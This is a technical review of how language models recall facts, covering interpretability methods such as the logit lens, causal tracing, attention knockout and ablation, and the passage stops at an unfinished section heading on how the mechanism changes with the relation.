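# Variation in How Language Models Recall Facts Across Relations, Subjects and Phrasings

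## What happens when a language model completes a fact, and how can it be observed?

Factual recall is the process by which a language model completes a sentence such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" with the correct word, "Italy". A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It learns associations between things and their attributes by training on large amounts of text, and stores them somewhere among its billions of numerical weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how the network gets from the sentence to the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

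Researchers split a fact into a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an attribute (Italy). In much of the early work, they looked for one process that would cover all facts. It is harder to establish whether a model uses the same process when the relation changes from countries to sports, the subject is obscure, or someone rewords the question. This matters in practice because some methods for correcting a model's facts change weights at locations that researchers identified through recall experiments.

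### From prompt to prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, which needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A lookup table then maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. From then on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. The two most important positions in this section are the last subject token, where the model has first processed the whole name, and the final position, here the word "of", where the model predicts the answer.

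The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest version of GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J, two older open models on which much of the recall research rests. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), and each part adds its output to the running vector. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

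$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output and $m_i^{\ell}$ the MLP output.

The MLP works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes a score for each position $j$, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. For the model to predict "Italy" at the word "of", attention heads have to move information from the Colosseum tokens to "of", either directly or through the words in between.

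In decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT models, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The network enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

Because the vector at each token draws only on that token and earlier ones, the vectors at a subject's name don't depend on the words that follow it. Compare "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "The Colosseum is in the city of". At the first layer, the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" draws only on the embeddings of "The" and the name, which are the same in both prompts. Each later layer draws only on the previous layer's vectors at those positions, which are also the same. The vectors at the name are therefore identical whether the rest of the prompt is about the Colosseum's country, city or architect. If the prompt names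 the relation first, as in "The country that contains the Colosseum is", the vectors at the name can depend on the relation.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) put "Fact:" in front of the Colosseum prompt in *Summing Up The Facts*, Pythia-2.8B, an open model, ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Each prediction is a single token, so for a longer attribute the studies score only the first token, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

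### Reading vectors as words

A vector in the middle of the network carries no labels. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, supplies some by applying the model's last step early:

$$\text{lens}(x_i^{\ell}) = W_U \cdot \text{norm}(x_i^{\ell})$$

The result is a ranking of vocabulary tokens for any layer and position. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, read at layer 20, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. They then copied that vector into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris. The vector evidently held both the country and the city, and the model output the city even though the lens ranked the country higher. The lens shows what can be read from a vector, but later layers may use other information in it or cancel the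 top token altogether.

Readings from early layers are weaker still. *Dissecting Recall* relies on the lens for some of its main measurements, and Geva and colleagues list among its limitations that it only approximates the contents of a vector, especially early in the network. The tuned lens tries to fix this by learning a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$:

$$\text{tuned}(x_i^{\ell}) = W_U \cdot \text{norm}(A_\ell x_i^{\ell} + b_\ell)$$

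*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) shows how much the correction matters by tracing how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". The plain lens shows the relevant computation only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens shows it from layer 3. The two lenses also give different results for early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds very common words at the top under the tuned lens but not under the plain lens, and treats the plain lens's early rankings as hard to trust. The layer at which an answer "appears" therefore depends partly on the lens. If answers to one relation seem to emerge later than answers to another, the gap could come from differences in how well the lens decodes each.

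Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to a single component. The final vector is a sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added, so once the rescaling factor $S$ is held fixed, the score of "Italy" is a sum too:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Italy}) = \sum_c \frac{c \cdot w_{\text{Italy}}}{S}$$

Here $c$ runs over the outputs of all components at the final position, and $w_{\text{Italy}}$ is the part of $W_U$ for "Italy". Each term is the direct effect of one component. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so Chughtai and colleagues also divide its term among the tokens it attends to. For the Colosseum prompt, head 22 in layer 23 adds 0.960 to the score of "Italy" through its attention to the subject tokens and 0.304 through its attention to the relation tokens.

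This kind of attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. A head that affects the output only through later layers scores near zero, no matter how much the prediction depends on it. A head can also score too high if a later MLP layer partly cancels its contribution.

### Changing vectors and watching the answer

Researchers change a model's internal computation to find out what information it uses. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt and save its internal vectors. They then run it on a second prompt, replacing one vector with the saved one. If the answer changes, the vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

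The results of activation patching depend on the pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the Colosseum. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark. Patching between "city of" and "country of" finds the components that determine which attribute the model outputs. Patching does not detect components that behave the same way in both prompts, even if they are necessary. For example, a patch between two landmarks will not reveal the components that make the answer a place name. The result also provides no evidence about prompts outside the set that the experimenter compared.

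The direction of the patch also matters. Copying vectors from a clean run into a corrupted one (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying them from a corrupted run into a clean one (noising) tests whether they are necessary. If the answer needs two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one does nothing. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism, and which part depends on how its components combine.

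Causal tracing is a form of denoising designed for facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, run the model three times: on the clean prompt, on the same prompt with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and on the noised prompt again but with one clean vector put back. The effect of that vector is

$$P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{noised subject, one clean vector}) - P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{noised subject})$$

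Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the Space Needle. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noised one. If restoring some vector raised the probability to 0.4, its effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the probability lost to the noise.

A clean vector from layer 15 already reflects the computations of all the layers below it, so a large effect at layer 15 does not show that the fact is stored there. In practice, experimenters also restore a window of neighbouring layers at once (Hase and colleagues use five by default, and ten in the Space Needle example), so a peak in the effect identifies a range of layers rather than a single one.

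The results of causal tracing can also depend on the noise used to corrupt the input. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that at a slightly lower noise level the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that changing the corruption or the metric can change the conclusion. It recommends swapping in other real tokens instead, because noise may push the network into states that ordinary text never produces. A checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for in-distribution corruption and a metric that suits the hypothesis, such as a logit difference where a raw probability would mislead. Causal tracing in its original form uses noised embeddings and raw probabilities, so it fits neither recommendation well. However, Meng and colleagues report that their results held up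 under several noise settings.

Attention knockout asks about routes. Geva and colleagues forbid one position to attend to another by treating it as if it came later in the text. For every head in the chosen layers they set the relevant entry of the attention mask to

$$M_{rc} = -\infty$$

where $r$ is the position that receives information and $c$ the one that would supply it. If blocking "of" from attending to the Colosseum tokens in some band of layers makes the probability of "Italy" collapse, then something that the answer needs travels along that route in those layers.

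A small drop is harder to interpret, because the information may already have been copied from the name to other positions. The words "is in the country of" all come after the name, so attention can copy facts about the Colosseum to any of them in a low layer, and the final position can then get those facts from "country" without attending to the name. Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and they limit it by blocking attention across a band of layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). Leakage seems to be common, judging by the Pythia-2.8B head described above. The head's contribution from the relation tokens is largest for "Italy" when the subject is the Colosseum, for "France" when it is the Eiffel Tower and for "India" when it is the Taj Mahal. The relation tokens are the same in all three prompts, so the difference must come from the subject.

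Chughtai and colleagues tested the explanation in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. One head promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When they blocked the relation tokens from attending to the name, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. So a head that attends only to the relation can still receive information about the subject through the relation tokens.

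Knockout also does damage when it blocks attention to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first token alone, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from about 60% to about 40%. A comparison between prompts that begin with the subject and prompts that do not must allow for this effect.

### Self-repair

To test whether a component matters, researchers can ablate it, which means replacing its output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on an unrelated prompt. They then measure how far the answer's score falls. The fall is often smaller than the component's direct effect, because other components' outputs change in response to the ablation.

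McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this on factual recall, using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts from CounterFact. Meng and colleagues published CounterFact, a dataset of single-sentence factual prompts that many recall studies use. After McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

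For single heads, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the quantity as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This effect has been found in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. It varies from token to token for the same head, and sometimes it overshoots, so that the model does better without the head.

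Perhaps 30% of it involves no compensating component at all. The model divides the final vector by a scaling factor that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the answer's score is 10, a head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the loss is 0.51 and the gain from rescaling is 0.20, so a 2% change in scale hides about two fifths of the head's contribution.

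In some cases, other components do take over when some are ablated. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, which completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". A few heads called name movers copy the name to the end, and when researchers ablate them, backup heads copy it instead. Ablating heads one at a time hardly identifies the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone separates the eight known backups from the other heads. This ranking scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were ablated scored 0.94.

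*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the word "repair". It argues that some of these heads already oppose the others in the intact model, and that removing one side exposes what the other was holding back. The dispute is recent and concerns this sentence task more than facts. On either reading, a small drop after an ablation is poor evidence that a component did little. The same head could look important for one relation and unimportant for another only because compensation was stronger in the second case. Chughtai and colleagues avoid part of the problem by cutting only the direct path from a component to the output, which leaves the later layers with their normal input.

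None of these tests is decisive alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a sensible standard for claiming that a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections, is enough for a task. Patching the circuit should restore the behaviour, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and replacing it with something simpler should preserve the behaviour. These results should also hold on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit.

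### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Experiments of this kind might give different results for countries than for sports. Whether the model then uses two mechanisms depends on what "mechanism" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three ways.

Saying that a model recalls two facts by the same mechanism can mean that it uses the same components for both, whether heads, MLP layers or neurons. Patching and ablation measure this most directly, and it matters to someone who wants to change the model's weights. The answer depends on which unit is compared, since two relations may both need the MLP in layer 6 but share none of its neurons. The model may also use the same component differently in two prompts. For example, a head can attend to the subject in one and to the relation in the other. How to score the overlap between two circuits is a separate question.

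Recalling two facts in the same way can mean following the same sequence of steps, even with different components. For example, a model might answer questions about a person's country and sport by first gathering attributes at the name and then copying out the requested one, but use one attention head to copy countries and another to copy sports. The steps themselves could also differ. Geva and colleagues note that a network could merge the subject and relation at various layers and positions, and could extract the attribute with attention, MLPs or both. Identifying the steps requires evidence of what information is at each location and the order in which it moves. This usually requires both a method for reading the model's internal states and an intervention on them.

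In the loosest sense, it can also mean the same function, that is, the same answers to the same questions. Chughtai and colleagues give a toy example of a model that must say whether a number is divisible by 6. One solution memorises the multiples of 6. Another gives one point for divisibility by 2 and one for divisibility by 3, and answers yes if the total is above 1.5. Both solutions give the same answers for the numbers that the first has memorised, though they compute them in entirely different ways.

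The three senses of "mechanism" can give different counts for a single prompt. GPT-2 small produces "Mary" through its name movers when it is intact, and through the backups when the name movers are removed. These are two mechanisms if we count by components, but one if we count by function. If we count by steps, the answer depends on whether the backups take the name from the same place and copy it in the same way, which we can't determine from an ablation score alone.

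## What is the standard account of factual recall, and how much does it cover?

The standard account dates from 2022 and 2023, and most later papers on factual recall start from it. Meng and colleagues found a place in the network where restoring internal vectors brings back a lost answer. Geva and colleagues then described a sequence of steps that runs through that place. The evidence comes mainly from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), and GPT-J (6 billion).

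### The site at the last subject token

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. On the clean prompts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject's tokens cut this to about 8.5%, a loss of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single clean vector at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, and this effect was the new finding. Restoring vectors at the final position in the last layers also had large effects, which was expected because the model's prediction is computed from that position.

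To see which part of the layer was responsible, they restored the MLP and attention outputs separately, ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. They also repeated the tracing with the MLPs at that token frozen at their noised values. Restoring a clean vector in the lowest layers then stopped working, while restoring one higher up worked about as well as before, apparently because the middle MLPs still have to process a low-layer vector but have already processed a higher one. Freezing attention produced no such change.

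From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector that encodes the subject and output its properties. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the final position. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, and tested the idea by rewriting one layer's weights with an editing method called ROME.

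The paper also reports exceptions that the averages hide. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is the first one, "Windows". When it recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, "Electric" makes little difference. In one low-confidence case, no MLP output inside the name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt.

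The sharpness of the site also depends on the method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing one subject with another instead of adding noise. The peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, perhaps partly because a swap, unlike noise, preserves whatever the two subjects have in common.

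Restoring several layers together exaggerates the peak further. With noise and raw probabilities, as in the original experiment, joint restoration gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Even the emphasis on the last subject token depends partly on the metric. With noise, the last subject token had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by the difference between two answers' scores. The paper does not call the noise results illusory, and other methods find the same region, but the original plots probably make recall look more concentrated than it is.

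### From a site to three steps

Causal tracing shows where restoring a clean vector can recover the answer. Geva and colleagues studied how information moves from the subject's name to the prediction. They randomly sampled CounterFact queries that each model answers correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J) and used attention knockout to block the final position from attending to other parts of the prompt.

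Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Relation information therefore seems to reach the final position before subject information, whether the prompt names the subject or the relation first. The evidence about the relation is weaker. In GPT-J, blocking the relation tokens anywhere in layers 5 to 20 reduced the probability by about 20%, but by under 5% when the first token of the prompt was left unblocked. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation in a single layer had no noticeable effect, perhaps because several layers carry the information.

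A finer knockout confirmed the importance of the last subject token. Blocking the final position's attention to the other subject tokens usually left the prediction intact, but blocking its attention to the last one typically reduced the prediction's probability by 50% to 100%.

The three steps are as follows:

1. Subject enrichment: early MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last subject token.
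2. Relation propagation: information about what the prompt asks reaches the final position.
3. Attribute extraction: attention heads in the upper layers use that information to pick out the requested attribute and bring it to the final position.

### Measuring enrichment

The evidence for the first step is a measure called the attributes rate. For each subject $s$, Geva and colleagues searched English Wikipedia for 100 paragraphs and kept those that contained the name exactly, in the text or in a title. They split the paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens shorter than three characters. This left a set $A_s$ of about 1,100 candidate attributes per subject. They then read the vector at the last subject token with the logit lens, took the set $T$ of its 50 top-ranked tokens, and computed

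$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|} \times 100\%$$

The rate rises through the layers to nearly 50%. For Iron Man, the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". Before the first layer, the average embedding of a subject's tokens has a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J.

To find the source of the attributes, they set either the MLP or the attention outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers, then measured the rate at layer 40. Zeroing the early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88%, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

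A high rate shows that the vector's top-ranked words tend to appear near the subject's name on Wikipedia, which doesn't establish that the vector contains facts about the subject. The vector for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, ranks "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" highly, but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The rate also gives little direct evidence about the attribute that the prompt asks for. When attention later extracted the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens. A few very poor ranks could have skewed that average, but many of the requested attributes must have been outside the top 50.

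*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) provides a stricter test. It compares how strongly MLP outputs at the subject promote that subject's attributes with how strongly they promote other subjects' attributes. The difference is positive in the newer models it examines, including Llama-3.1-8B, so the enrichment is specific to the subject. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the difference is largest at layer 30 of 32, excluding the final layer. The measurement uses the model's output matrix, which may favour late layers, but the result does not show that enrichment finishes early.

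Recall also does not require all of the MLPs. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) finds that the smallest set of layers sufficient to recall an attribute is often sparse and scattered.

### How often does attention extract the answer?

For the third step, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to read what each attention layer adds to the final position. They counted an extraction event whenever the top token was the model's eventual answer, and did the same for the MLPs. The table gives the share of queries with an event in at least one layer.

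| Output examined | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, with the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, with the non-subject tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLP | 31.3% | 41.0% |

Attention is clearly the more common extractor, and it works best with access to both the subject and the relation. It also depends on enrichment, since feeding the attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer cut the extraction rate by up to half.

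But this account doesn't cover many of the queries. In GPT-2 XL, almost a third of the queries have no attention layer whose top token is the answer. For some of these, an MLP at the final position extracts the answer instead. Geva and colleagues report 10.2% for these MLP-only cases, but it is unclear whether they mean 10.2% of all queries or of the queries with an MLP event. About 22% of queries on the first reading, and about 29% on the second, have no extraction event of either kind, even though the model answered them all correctly.

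A missing extraction event doesn't prove that the model used some other process, because the strict criterion excludes cases where an attention layer ranks the answer second or several layers each raise it a little. Likewise, an extraction event doesn't prove that the model used the standard process in the 30% of queries where attention extracts the answer even with the subject blocked. Information about the subject may have leaked through other positions, or the relation alone may have been enough to guess the answer.

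The two founding papers also differ on what attention does. Meng and colleagues argue that MLPs store the facts and attention copies the result. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head link one of the subject's tokens to the answer. One head, for instance, links "Finnish" with "Finland" and "Blackhawks" with "Chicago". The estimate is approximate because it applies the weights to raw token embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that the heads receive. If it is roughly right, some of what the model knows about a subject is stored in the attention heads, and a search confined to MLPs will miss it.

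Changing the relation in a prompt can also change which heads matter. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the last subject token changed most when the relation changed, relative to when the year changed. Removing the information those heads carried from that token changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts. Removing the same kind of contribution from random heads, matched for size, changed it in 8% to 12%. This strongly supports extraction by heads that respond to the relation.

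The same experiments showed a role for MLPs at the final position that the three-step account omits. The final position also attends directly to the year, and this signal alone recovers 37% to 49% of the difference in score between the right club and the club of another year. Almost all of that recovery disappeared when Niwa and colleagues held the final-position MLPs fixed. Attention therefore brings the year to the final position, where the MLPs use it to favor one club.

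### Wrong answers

Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the models answered correctly. This suits a study of successful recall, but it doesn't show whether the same steps also produce errors. If they do, the account describes how a model uses associations in general, whether true or false.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, put 12,293 factual queries to LLaMA-3-8B, which answered 3,506 correctly. They blocked attention from the subject and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. They classed 1,406 wrong answers as associated hallucinations because the shift exceeded the average for correct answers. One example is that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name in the training data. The other 7,381 wrong answers depended less on the subject.

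The associated errors showed nearly the same pattern as correct answers. Disturbing the subject's vectors, the flow of attention or the final position's vectors had an effect at similar layers in both groups. The match in attention is partly due to Cheang and colleagues using attention blocking to define the groups, but the other two interventions are separate evidence. For the remaining errors, all three effects were much weaker. The boundary is crude because the threshold is an average over correct answers, so some correct answers will also fall below it.

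An earlier study, *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), found that errors in Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J can arise at two steps. In some cases, the early and middle MLPs enrich the subject's representation with little information about the right answer. In others, they add plenty, but attention fails to separate the right answer from the subject's other attributes. Enrichment can therefore succeed while extraction fails, which is a good reason to treat them as separate steps.

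### Other models, and models that read in both directions

The same broad layout appears in newer models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds two important sites in every language model it tests, one in early layers at the subject's tokens and one in middle-to-late layers at the final position. The roles of MLPs and attention vary more between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) finds that early attention matters more than early MLPs in Qwen-based models.

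Masked diffusion models are a harder test. The models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and each position can attend to tokens on both sides, so the model could combine the subject and relation at many more positions.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used causal tracing to compare two masked diffusion models with autoregressive models of similar size: LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. For the diffusion models, they appended eight masked tokens to the prompt and read the answer from the prediction at the first. All four models had the same early site, in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on removing MLP outputs, identified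 the same layers in the diffusion models. LLaDA is the more informative case because it was trained from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights and could have inherited the site.

The effect at the site was weaker in the diffusion models. Since tracing effects tend to be larger for facts that a model is confident about, Park and Jo compared facts to which both models in a pair gave similar probabilities. For facts with a clean probability between 0.7 and 0.8, restoring the best layer at the last subject token recovered 68% of the lost probability in LLaMA-3 and 20% in LLaDA. It recovered 74% in Qwen2.5 and 46% in Dream. The diffusion model in each pair had a smaller effect at every level of confidence. LLaDA's effect was 18% to 57% of LLaMA-3's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% of Qwen2.5's.

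Park and Jo conclude that recall is spread over more layers and positions in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones. That is the natural reading, but the method may contribute to the difference. In a diffusion model, unlike an autoregressive one, the restored subject position can attend to later words that have taken in the noised name, so some of the damage may get back to the restored position.

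Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, replaced the subject with mask tokens, which these models see in training, instead of adding noise. In LLaDA-8B, restoring layers 0 to 8 at the subject recovered about 94% of the lost probability. Restoring the MLPs of layers 1 to 8 alone recovered 78%, and restoring the attention of layer 0 alone recovered 24%, but restoring both again recovered about 94%. Restoring ten layers at a time also produced a second peak in later layers, which single-layer tests showed was the sum of many small effects.

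They then restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in layer 0. The layer kept 84% of its effect when those tokens could attend only to the relation's words, and 21% when they could attend only to the subject's own tokens. This means that in LLaDA, the vector at the subject already contains information about the relation when the early MLPs process it, so they can look up the requested attribute directly. In GPT-2 XL, if the subject comes first, the early MLPs have to enrich it without information about the relation. Both kinds of model use early MLPs at the subject's tokens, but the steps they follow there are probably different.

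## Is the answer read out by one component or added up from several?

Geva and colleagues looked for a single layer whose top-ranked token was the answer, but found none for at least a fifth of the queries that GPT-2 XL answered correctly. Chughtai and colleagues argue that several components each raise the answer's score a little, which could explain such cases. Most of these components also raise the scores of some wrong answers, but these differ from one component to another, so the right answer gets the highest total when the model adds up the contributions.

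They call recall additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components independently raise the correct answer's score through their direct effect on the output.
2. The components differ in kind, meaning that they raise clearly different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions coincide on the correct answer, even if some of the components would rank another token first on their own.

Suppose a model is completing "The Colosseum is in the country of" and has only four candidate answers. One attention head reads the subject and adds 2 to the scores of Italy and Rome. Another reads the relation and adds 2 to the scores of Italy, Spain and France.

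| Heads at work | Italy | Rome | Spain | France | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Two copies of the subject head | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |

With both heads, the softmax gives Italy a probability of

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3e^2} \approx 0.71$$

The subject head alone can't separate Italy from Rome, and the relation head alone can't separate Italy from Spain or France. The last row shows why the second condition is needed. Two copies of the subject head give Italy the same score of 4, but Rome's score rises too, so Italy's probability stays below one half.

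Every transformer adds up the outputs of its components, so the fact that the contributions sum to the answer's score is no evidence for this account. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) rebuilds a model's scores from the separate outputs with an error of at most 0.0001, but the same reconstruction would work for a model that looked up "Italy" in a single head. The claim depends on the three conditions, and the hardest part to establish is the independence required by the first.

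### Sorting heads by where they read

Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering 10 relations with 6 to 15 subjects each, and studied them mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They kept prompts for which the model ranked the right answer in its top ten, usually first. For each subject they also listed other attributes (for Kobe Bryant, "NBA" and "Lakers"), and for each relation other possible answers (for sports, "tennis" and "golf"). GPT-4 drafted these lists and the researchers filtered them. With these lists, the researchers could see which wrong answers a component raises alongside the right one.

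To find out where a head gets its contribution, they split its direct logit attribution by source token. The contribution of token $k$ to the score of answer $a$ is

$$\text{DLA}_k(a) = \frac{\alpha_k \, \text{norm}(x_k) \, W_V W_O \cdot w_a}{S}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the head's attention from the final position to token $k$, and $x_k$ is that token's vector when it enters the layer. The head's matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. As before, $w_a$ is the answer's part of the unembedding matrix and $S$ is the rescaling factor. Adding up the terms separately for the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens gives a total for each.

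They average both totals over all prompts with the same relation. A head is a subject head for that relation if its subject total is more than ten times its relation total, and a relation head if its relation total is more than ten times its subject total. Every other important head is a mixed head. For example, head 22 in layer 23 is mixed because it raised "Italy" only about three times as much from the Colosseum tokens as from the relation tokens.

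**Subject heads** read attributes from the enriched vector at the subject's name. To see what such a head extracts, Chughtai and colleagues fixed its attention entirely on the last subject token and decoded the output. Head 9 in layer 21 gives basketball for Michael Jordan, soccer for David Beckham and tennis for Roger Federer. It gives no confident answer for Stephen Hawking, and for the Colosseum it gives "fight". Another head, which responds to countries, gives Italy for the Colosseum but "Jordan" for Michael Jordan, presumably because the surname is also a country. With its attention fixed, each head is a linear map from the name's vector to an attribute, which fits other evidence that linear functions can decode some relations. The map works only from name to attribute, which they see as a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B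 is A".

Many subject heads extract their attribute even when the prompt is about a different attribute, which the paper calls misfiring. In the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still noticeably raises the score for "basketball". Head 17 in layer 22 is a subject head that extracts basketball but no other sport. It attends strongly to Jordan's name regardless of the relation in the prompt, and less strongly to the names of athletes in other sports.

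Misfiring could explain why irrelevant attributes rank highly in the model's output. When the prompt asks for Stephen Hawking's university, "CBE", a British honour, ranks 31st out of about 50,000 tokens. Other examples are weaker evidence. "Paris" ranks third when the prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's country, but the tokens "Paris" and "France" are so closely related that a component promoting "France" would tend to promote "Paris" too.

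**Relation heads** promote many possible answers without favouring the right one. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the strongest relation head ranks "games" first, "soccer" 6th, "violin" 28th and "basketball" 31st. It seems to promote things that one can play. To test whether these heads depend on the subject, the researchers copied the outputs of the top five from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another. Average performance on sports stayed the same, and one of two measures for countries fell slightly.

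**Mixed heads** draw on both the subject and the relation. For the Jordan prompt, head 15 in layer 22 adds 0.397 to "basketball" from the name and 1.026 from the relation tokens.

MLPs at the final position behave much like relation heads but cover a wider set of answers. On a prompt about which country the Eiffel Tower is in, their summed output ranks Niger first and doesn't include France in the top fifty. Across a range of relations, they raise the correct answer less than they raise other answers of the same kind.

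Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models come to work this way because several short computations are easier to learn than one long one. Because of the softmax, slightly raising the logits of wrong answers also adds little to the loss, as long as the right answer's logit ends up well ahead.

### How the mix changes with the relation

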